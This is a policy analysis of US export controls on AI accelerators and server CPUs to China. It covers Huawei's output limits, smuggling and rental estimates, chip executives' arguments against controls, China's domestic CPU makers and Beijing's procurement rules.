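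As introduced in May 2025, the bill covered chips classified under 3A090 and related entries, which would have excluded most CPUs. Extending it to CPUs would be expensive because distributors resell server CPUs by the million, often for computers with no internet connection, whereas Nvidia sells large accelerators to data centres that expect technical supervision. Location checks could also give China another reason to refuse American chips, since its regulators had already asked Nvidia about tracking functions in the H20.

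Congress was close to a decision in December 2026. It had been considering at least four bills, and the remaining three besides the Chip Security Act had different targets:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict the sale and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department more power over computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

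*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the House and Senate negotiators' agreed text of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the bill takes language from the AI Overwatch, Match and Chip Security Acts. As of 9 December, the bill still needed final votes and the president's signature.

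### What Huawei can make

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei is now the main domestic alternative. Its best accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies in one package. Its specifications are close to the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well.

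Huawei's 2025 output is uncertain. The company reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department expected 200,000. Even if Huawei had made 400,000 chips, all of them 910Cs, they would have had the computing power of about 240,000 H100s. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could provide at least two and a half times as much.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited Huawei's chip output more than the supply of processor dies did. McGuire cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have had as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked HBM. The United States had restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Many of Huawei's dies came from TSMC rather than Chinese foundries. TSMC had made nearly three million of them in 2023 and 2024 in breach of US rules, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs.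 That one failure gave Huawei several years' worth of dies, but the control on memory kept it from using most of them quickly.

Manufacturing also limits how fast each chip can be. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and it still uses a seven-nanometre process to make Huawei's accelerators, the same process generation used for Nvidia's A100 in 2020. According to McGuire, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. In Huawei's plans, its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, had a lower TPP than the 910C.

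McGuire tested whether Huawei could compensate by making more chips. He assumed that it would make 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice what he thought realistic. The total computing power of those chips would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia would make better chips and more of them.

Later estimates agree fairly well. In 2026, Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it could not get foreign memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours controls, cites figures from the Institute for Progress that put Huawei at 1% to 2% of American production in 2026. These forecasts rely partly on the same public information, including Huawei's announced plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement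 between independent estimates would be. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would invalidate all of them.

Huawei's difficulties mainly reflect restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory, rather than on AI chips themselves. Restricting Nvidia's chips has such an effect because these other restrictions keep Huawei from making good substitutes. They do less to prevent China from making substitutes for foreign CPUs, because most CPUs need no high-bandwidth memory and SMIC's existing process is good enough for a usable server CPU, though its capacity is limited.

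### China's share of the world's AI computing power

Estimates of China's computing power depend on which chips they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 at just over 5% of the world's total, and falling. That leaves out smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which allows a rough comparison:

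| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| The same, plus the median estimate of smuggling | about 1.7 million | about 9% |
| All sources, including rented chips | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 9% to 24% |

The last row uses ChinaTalk's range, and its central estimate of 2.8 million is 14% of the total. Because the rows combine estimates by different people, the differences between them are approximate. But smuggling and rental together may well have more than doubled the computing power that Chinese companies could use, so a control that looks very strict in official sales figures can be considerably weaker in practice.

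One possible baseline for these shares is the 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the controls. If China had kept a similar share of the world's AI chips, it would have had four or five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This comparison suggests that the controls had a large effect, but it probably overstates it, because the baseline includes gaming cards and American companies have since greatly increased their spending on AI data centres. According to McGuire, American cloud companies invest seven times as much in them as their Chinese competitors. If China's share followed investment alone, it would be 12.5%, close to ChinaTalk's central estimate for all sources.

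McGuire replies that Chinese companies invest so little because they cannot buy the chips. That is probably partly true, and the $35 billion order for graphics cards shows they have money to spend. But they also earn less from cloud services than Amazon or Microsoft, so they might have fallen behind anyway.

### The effect on Chinese AI models

Chinese developers have repeatedly said they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company and that money never had been. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to training it with less computing power. Lin Junyang, then a leading developer of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research.

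Beijing's decisions support developers' claims of a chip shortage, although developers can gain from such claims, which excuse a weaker model and may persuade Beijing to allow more imports. In July 2026, Beijing reportedly let companies buy H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference. Officials trying to build up Huawei would probably not have made that exception if they had thought its chips were good enough for training.

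In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than the difference in hardware might lead one to expect. According to McGuire, the computing power used to train the leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so it doubles roughly every six months. If computing power were all that mattered, a developer with half as much as its rivals would be about six months behind, and one with a fifth as much would be more than 13 months behind.

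Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by reading published research, training on the answers of American models and copying approaches that others have shown to work. They have also become very good at using limited hardware, partly because they had to. All of this helps developers with fewer chips to follow, but they would find it harder to take the lead. Computing power also determines how many users a company can serve and how many agents it can run, which a comparison of the best models does not measure.

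### Whether the controls worked or backfired

McGuire concluded that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls work. He warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The forecast is untested because only a small fraction of that number reached users in China.

The Trump administration decided to allow H200 exports to China partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia and that the controls were therefore losing their effect. Others, of whom Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best known, argue that the controls backfired because they gave Huawei a market that Nvidia had dominated.

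The argument that the controls have backfired is strongest when it concerns demand. Chinese cloud companies once had little reason to buy an inferior chip with unfamiliar software, and now they have to. Their orders pay for Huawei's research, and their engineers find and fix faults in its software. But extra demand does not give Huawei the lithography machines and memory it lacks. In the short run, the controls have therefore removed more computing power than they have led China to create. That could change over ten years, especially if the extra revenue helps Chinese companies make their own equipment and HBM.

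Nobody can observe what would have happened without controls, and there is no similar country without them to compare with China. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so Huawei would have made accelerators anyway, perhaps much faster and with TSMC's help. Chinese companies would have bought more from Nvidia, but TSMC's capacity was limited and American companies would have bid for the same chips. Chinese engineers might have put less effort into efficiency, or had the same ideas and applied them to larger models.

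Beijing's own restrictions have made the effects of the American controls even harder to separate since August 2025. Until then, Washington decided which Nvidia chips Chinese companies could legally buy. Since then, the United States has been willing to allow sales of the H20 and later the H200, but China has held most of them back. The American restriction on Blackwell chips has still applied. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025, so Beijing was keeping a large supply from its own companies.

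Beijing's limits on chip imports are hard to explain as a bargaining tactic, since Washington had already offered the better chips and Beijing still let in only a few. Protecting Huawei's market is a more convincing motive. The American controls also contributed, because Beijing had learned from them that a supplier could disappear within weeks. If China had never faced a cut-off, it might have been more willing to depend on Nvidia. Some of the shortage Beijing now imposes may therefore be a delayed effect of the controls, though trade statistics cannot show how much.

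## What chip executives argue

Arm CEO Rene Haas argues that the US would have difficulty banning AI CPUs because CPUs have so many uses that it is hard to single out those meant for AI. He says regulators cannot set limits on performance and memory bandwidth as they can for Nvidia's GPUs, so they "would have to limit everything" (Cherney, *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*). Haas was speaking in an interview on 2 June 2026, the day Arm announced ByteDance as a customer for its AGI CPU.

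The phrase "nearly impossible" is Reuters' paraphrase. Haas also said that the United States could try to control CPUs, but that this would be harder than controlling AI chips. He is almost certainly right about the difficulty, since even the controls on AI chips have been widely evaded. The stronger claim, that controlling CPUs is nearly impossible, holds only if each step of the argument does.

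### CPUs as oil

An earlier version of Cherney's story quotes Haas as saying that CPUs are "kind of like oil relative to the application space". The comparison fits CPUs as a class, but not every product. Phones don't use 136-core server chips, and a hospital can run its database on a much smaller chip. GPUs also had many uses when BIS first restricted them, so BIS exempted most gaming cards.

Oil is also a poor comparison because its supply is less concentrated. Dozens of countries produce it, and a buyer who loses one supplier can usually find another. Intel and AMD dominate the market for server CPUs. Intel had about 60% of it in 2025, down from over 90% in 2019, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. TSMC makes most of the alternatives, including Arm's chip, and the United States can restrict sales of those chips through its foreign direct product rule.

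Governments also restrict oil without separating its uses. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's supply without needing to know which barrels would go to the navy. But that embargo was an extreme measure, taken months before the two countries went to war. The comparison supports Haas's view that a general CPU ban would be "a pretty hardcore cut" more than it supports the view that nobody could impose one.

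### Where a limit could go

Whether a technical limit can single out AI CPUs depends on what the CPUs do. The existing measures work reasonably well for CPUs that replace accelerators. The Xeon 6980P exceeds the TPP thresholds because of its matrix unit. The bandwidth limit that Intel described to its Chinese customers in 2025 would cover the AMD CPUs with high-bandwidth memory that Microsoft uses in its servers.

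Haas is right about CPUs that run agents' programs, because a chip that suits this work is a good server chip. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) low enough to cover his own company's chip would also cover Xeons with their matrix units switched off.

Price helps investigators find AI accelerators in trade data, but it would not help them find CPUs meant for AI. One customs code covers both AI servers and general-purpose ones, so *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, uses price to tell them apart. It infers that many of the servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia contain AI chips because the average price is $350,000 to $450,000. A server with two Vera CPUs costs far less, and a bank might pay about the same for its own servers.

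BIS could still set a limit that spares most processors. For example, requiring a licence for any CPU with more than 60 cores would not affect phones and laptops, which have far fewer. The rule would cover Arm's AGI CPU, Nvidia's Vera, both Xeons discussed earlier and the 96-core AMD chips that DeepSeek tested. But it would also cover the same chips when banks and online shops use them, and DeepSeek could switch to 48-core CPUs because its sandboxes run independently. BIS would then have to keep lowering the limit, whereas officials repeatedly raised computer speed limits in the 1990s.

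The United States would have to restrict a large part of the ordinary server market to affect AI agents at all, and buyers could partly avoid the restriction by using smaller chips.

### Bans without a threshold

Export controls also don't have to rely on a chip's performance, so the lack of a performance threshold doesn't mean they would have to cover every CPU. The United States has already restricted CPUs in other ways. It withdrew Intel's licence to sell laptop chips to Huawei, and it requires a licence for practically any current CPU if the exporter knows that the Chinese military will use it. The November 2026 foundry rule stopped TSMC from making many Chinese-designed processors, whatever their purpose.

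Each of these measures leaves most CPU sales unrestricted, as would a ban on sales to named Chinese AI developers. Such a ban would be easy to write but much harder to enforce, because the developers could buy CPUs through resellers or rent servers.

Governments have also come close to restricting all chip exports, in the ban on Russia, but the latest estimates suggest that the value of Russia's chip imports stayed above its pre-war level. A similar ban on China would cost exporters far more. Haas's conclusion holds if "banning" AI CPUs means stopping Chinese developers from getting them while leaving ordinary trade intact, but his argument does not rule out making them scarcer or more expensive for particular buyers.

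### Lost sales and stronger rivals

Haas has also argued that controls are undesirable, which is a separate question from whether they are feasible. SupplyChainBrain's *Arm CEO Sides With Nvidia Against U.S. Export Limits on China* reports a June 2025 interview in which he said it was "not good" to "force other ecosystems to grow up", because this shrank the market and hurt consumers.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made that case more often and in more detail. In May 2025 he called the controls on AI chips a failure, and in October he said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He argues that the controls cost American companies a huge market and give the revenue to their Chinese competitors. *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reports his estimate that China could have been worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year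 if the company had been allowed to offer competitive products.

Some of the loss was real. Nvidia expected the licence requirement for the H20 to cost it about $8 billion in revenue in the quarter from May to July 2025. Without that loss, its revenue for the quarter would have been about $54.7 billion instead of $46.7 billion.

Supporters of controls can point out that Nvidia's revenue still rose 56% in a year. When the whole industry is short of advanced chips and memory, Nvidia can often make a chip for another customer instead of for China. The controls then cost Nvidia the difference between what the two customers would have paid, which may be small. This argument is weaker over ten years, because supply may catch up with demand, and a Chinese company that has spent years building data centres around Huawei's chips may no longer want Nvidia's.

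Huang said in 2025 that Huawei had become "quite formidable", but shortages of memory and chipmaking equipment limit how fast Huawei can fill new orders. Relaxing the controls might also fail to restore Nvidia's sales, since Beijing has kept most of the licensed H200s out of mainland China. Even if American controls led Beijing to avoid relying on Nvidia, repealing them would not reverse that decision.

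### The choice of software

Huang's argument about software concerns CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. CUDA developers can draw on nearly twenty years of code that Nvidia and others have adapted to its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much newer and has had fewer users. When a company moves its models to CANN, its engineers find faults and write missing tools, which makes the move easier for the next company. Huang fears that enough of these moves would create a rival standard that Chinese companies could export.

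There is some evidence that Chinese companies are moving towards Chinese chips. Gordon notes that in August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1 with a feature that improves its performance on Chinese-made chips. But Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards, all of which use CUDA. Beijing also pushes companies towards Chinese chips, so American controls explain only part of the change.

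The deeper disagreement is about what the United States gains from an American standard. Huang said in 2025 that he wanted to make the "American tech stack the global standard". That would bring American companies revenue and some influence over how others build AI. It could also give Washington leverage, because losing access would hurt a country that depends on CUDA. But each time Washington uses that leverage by withholding chips, it gives other countries more reason to avoid depending on them. People who want to sell now to keep China dependent therefore have to say when, if ever, the United States should use that dependence.

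The argument is weaker for CPUs, because it is easier to move their software to another supplier's chips. Hygon's server chips use the same instruction set as Intel's and AMD's. Huawei's Kunpeng and Arm's AGI CPU both use Arm's instruction set, so much of the software that ByteDance adapts for the AGI CPU could later run on Kunpeng with little change. Selling the AGI CPU in China may therefore earn Arm money without tying its customers to American or British suppliers.

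### Huang at the Senate

On 3 December 2026 Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which mainly wanted to know how restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. He did not ask the senators to lift the controls, and said that the government sets policy and Nvidia has to comply.

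Huang's two aims conflict when chips are scarce, because every chip sold abroad is one fewer for American customers. His compromise is to sell China older products. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told Senator Katie Britt that older generations of American technology should be allowed to compete abroad, provided the government permitted the sales. Britt called this "totally unacceptable".

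An "older" chip can still be far better than anything a Chinese buyer could get in China. Selling it would therefore take customers from Huawei, as Huang hopes, but it would also give Chinese developers more computing power, as supporters of controls fear. Which effect matters more depends on whether one worries more about Huawei in ten years or about Chinese AI models in the next two.

The committee's leaders did not discuss this choice in their opening statements. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States. Few people would disagree,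 but this does not establish which chips the Chinese military needs or whether it could get them anyway.

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but he later told the senators that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, measured by the power it uses, has ended up there.

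Huang blamed the difficulty of tracking chips after Nvidia sells them to computer makers, which sell them to data centres, which rent them to others. "The challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem", he said. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to check the identity and location of its chips, but Huang said not every customer or country would accept it.

Sellers can still do a lot to limit shipments when the rule is clear and the risk of punishment is serious. According to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered.

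### AMD, Intel and the industry association

Other American chip companies share many of Huang's concerns but put them differently. Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that she understood the need to protect American technology but wanted a balance that would still let other countries adopt it widely, since they would otherwise turn to other suppliers. AMD's exposure to the controls on AI chips is fairly small. It reported selling about $390 million of the MI308, its counterpart to the H20, to China in the last quarter of 2025. That was just under 4% of its total revenue of $10.27 billion for the quarter (Sun 2026).

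In 2023 Intel's chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, argued that a company could not give up a quarter or more of its market and still pay for the research and factories that the United States wanted. This argument fits Intel better than Nvidia or AMD, because Intel makes many of its own chips and an advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars whether or not it runs at full capacity. Supporters of controls can answer that the government could make up for lost sales with subsidies, which would at least show taxpayers what the policy costs.

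The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents all three companies, accepts that national security requires some controls. In July 2023 it asked the government to study the effects of existing restrictions before adding more, and to coordinate new rules with allies. It warned that broad, unclear or purely American controls would harm the industry without keeping the technology from China. The argument against purely American controls is the industry's most relevant to CPUs, because there would be more ways to obtain CPUs if Britain, Taiwan and Japan did not support a control.

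Companies can still make such arguments about the latest rule, because BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises affected businesses to consider raising their concerns directly or through trade associations.

### China's own server CPUs

The warning that controls create competitors is easier to check for CPUs than for most chips, because China already has several CPU designers. Four of them matter most for servers:

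| Maker | Instruction set | On the Entity List since | Cores in a recent server CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | x86, as in Intel's and AMD's chips | 2019 | up to 128, in a design made public in 2025 |
| Huawei (Kunpeng) | Arm | 2019 | 64 in 2019, up to 192 planned for late 2026 |
| Phytium | Arm | 2021 | 64 |
| Loongson | LoongArch, its own | 2023 | up to 64 |

Chinese CPUs are usable but behind. When Loongson introduced its 3C6000 series in 2025, it compared the 16-core and 32-core versions with 2021 Intel Xeons with the same core counts. That suggests a gap of about four years by Loongson's own account, and independent tests might show a larger one. Huawei's planned 192-core Kunpeng would match the core count of a CPU that AMD started selling in October 2024, though equal core counts do not mean equal speed. A four-year gap matters less for agents than for training, because older CPUs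 can run most sandboxes well enough.

Manufacturing is a bigger constraint than design. Phytium used TSMC until 2021, when the United States added it to the Entity List and TSMC reportedly stopped taking its orders. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020. Both now depend on Chinese foundries, where CPUs compete with AI accelerators for the most advanced production lines. Loongson has avoided some of this competition by using older processes, which limit the speed of its chips.

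To estimate roughly how much this competition matters, suppose a server CPU needs as much advanced silicon as one of the two dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator. Ten thousand CPUs, more than DeepSeek's whole sandbox cluster appears to need, would then use as much silicon as 5,000 accelerators, or about 2% of the 200,000 to 300,000 that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could finish in 2025. A million CPUs for China's cloud companies would use as much as 500,000 accelerators, more than Huawei made that year. China could therefore supply a few favoured AI developers quite easily, but replacing Intel and AMD across its internet industry would be much harder.

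The Chinese makers also still appear much smaller, judging by sales. In 2024, Hygon had revenue of about 9.2 billion yuan ($1.3 billion), some of it from accelerators, and Loongson had about 0.5 billion yuan ($70 million). Intel's revenue from China that year was about $15.5 billion. The comparison is imperfect because Intel's figure includes laptop chips that leave China inside finished computers, and neither Huawei nor Phytium publishes its CPU sales.

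Chinese customers' behaviour in 2026 is probably better evidence. In February, Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons in China, with delays of up to six months, according to Reuters' *Intel, AMD Notify China Customers of Long Delays for CPUs* (2026). By July, some server CPU prices there had risen by more than 40%, according to James's *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (2026). Customers still signed agreements with Intel and AMD that commit them to buy certain volumes for about a year without a fixed price, and some agreements run for two years or more.

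The Star's *Intel, AMD sign server CPU deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the suppliers' strong position to demand from AI data centres. Buyers with a good domestic alternative would have been less willing to accept the deals' terms. But Chinese-made CPUs may also have been in short supply, so the agreements do not show whether customers disliked those chips or could not get enough of them.

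### Beijing's purchasing rules

China began replacing Intel and AMD before the United States imposed any broad control on CPUs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences started the Loongson CPU project in 2001. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had told government offices to remove foreign computers and software within three years.

The rules have since become more specific. In December 2023 a state testing agency published a list of 18 processors it considered "safe and reliable". All were from Chinese companies, so the list excluded Intel and AMD. Under new guidelines, government and Communist Party bodies above the township level were told to buy computers that met this standard. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that officials had also told the large telecom operators to remove foreign processors from their core networks by 2027.

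These instructions have visibly affected purchasing. China Telecom, one of the operators, invited bids for about 156,000 servers for 2024 and 2025. According to Chinese press reports, about two-thirds of them were to have Chinese-designed CPUs.

American controls therefore explain at most part of the shift to Chinese CPUs. They may have sped it up, since the 2019 instruction came only months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. But the Chinese government began supporting domestic processors long before that, and it would have security reasons to do so even if the United States promised never to restrict CPUs, because Chinese officials worry about foreign surveillance as well as supply.

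China's purchasing rules apply mainly to government bodies and state-owned companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are private and can still choose Intel or AMD, which have better products and familiar software. A broad American ban would push these companies toward Hygon and Huawei, which Beijing has not yet forced them to buy from. Executives are right that this would help their Chinese competitors, though in the short run foundry capacity would limit how many chips those competitors could sell.

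### The revenue at stake

Chip executives have a great deal of money at stake in this debate:

| Company | Period | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2024 | 29% |
| AMD | 2024 | 24% |
| Arm | year to March 2024 | about a fifth |
| Nvidia | year to January 2025 | 13% |
| Nvidia | May to July 2025 | 6% |

Such shares depend on how a company assigns its sales. In the 2025 quarter, Nvidia attributed $2.8 billion in sales to China based on customers' billing addresses. It billed $10.1 billion to Singapore, but said it almost always shipped those products elsewhere. Nvidia's share is also the least relevant to a CPU ban, because most of its Chinese sales have been GPUs.

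Intel would probably lose the most. In February 2026, customers in China provided more than 20% of its revenue. Its data-centre business had revenue of about $6.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If China's share of that business is similar, a complete ban on selling server CPUs to China would affect about $5 billion of sales a year. Intel could have sold many of those chips to other customers during the 2026 shortage, so it would have lost less at first.

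Arm's stake in chip sales is newer. It still licenses its designs to other companies but now also sells finished chips, Haas said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*. In March 2026 Arm forecast $1 billion in revenue from its AGI CPU over its 2027 and 2028 financial years. By May, customers wanted more than $2 billion worth, but Arm kept its forecast at $1 billion because it had not secured enough supply, according to 金融界's *“CPU文艺复兴”正在上演!* (2026). In September Haas was much more confident of reaching $2 billion. Arm expects the chip to bring in $15 billion a year in about five years, nearly four times the company's total revenue in the year to March 2025.

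Arm has not said how much of this will come from ByteDance. A performance threshold is least able to single out AI work like ByteDance's agent sandboxes, which TechNode's *ByteDance’s Volcano Engine to bring Arm AGI CPU-powered agentic sandboxes to market* (2026) also mentions. A manager at ByteDance's cloud business told Caixin that early tests showed good potential for ordinary cloud work too. The same customer can thus use the same chip for both purposes, which supports what Haas said about telling AI CPUs apart.

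His interest in a sale to ByteDance is a good reason to check his argument, because he gains if officials believe a ban is hopeless, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Executives know their products better than most officials do, but the industry's record is mixed. Companies were right about the flaw in BIS's first performance formula but wrong about how soon 32-processor servers would be widely available in 2002. Huang was also wrong in 2025 when he said there was no evidence of smuggling.

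Supporters of controls have interests of their own. Dario Amodei, who has argued for strict chip controls since at least January 2025, runs Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with DeepSeek and Alibaba. The US government also has a financial interest in chip sales, since it charges a 25% tariff on H200s bound for China and agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in Intel.

Published data sheets support much of Haas's claim about thresholds. Claims about lost revenue are harder to check because only the companies know how many server CPUs they sell to each Chinese customer and who else would have bought them.
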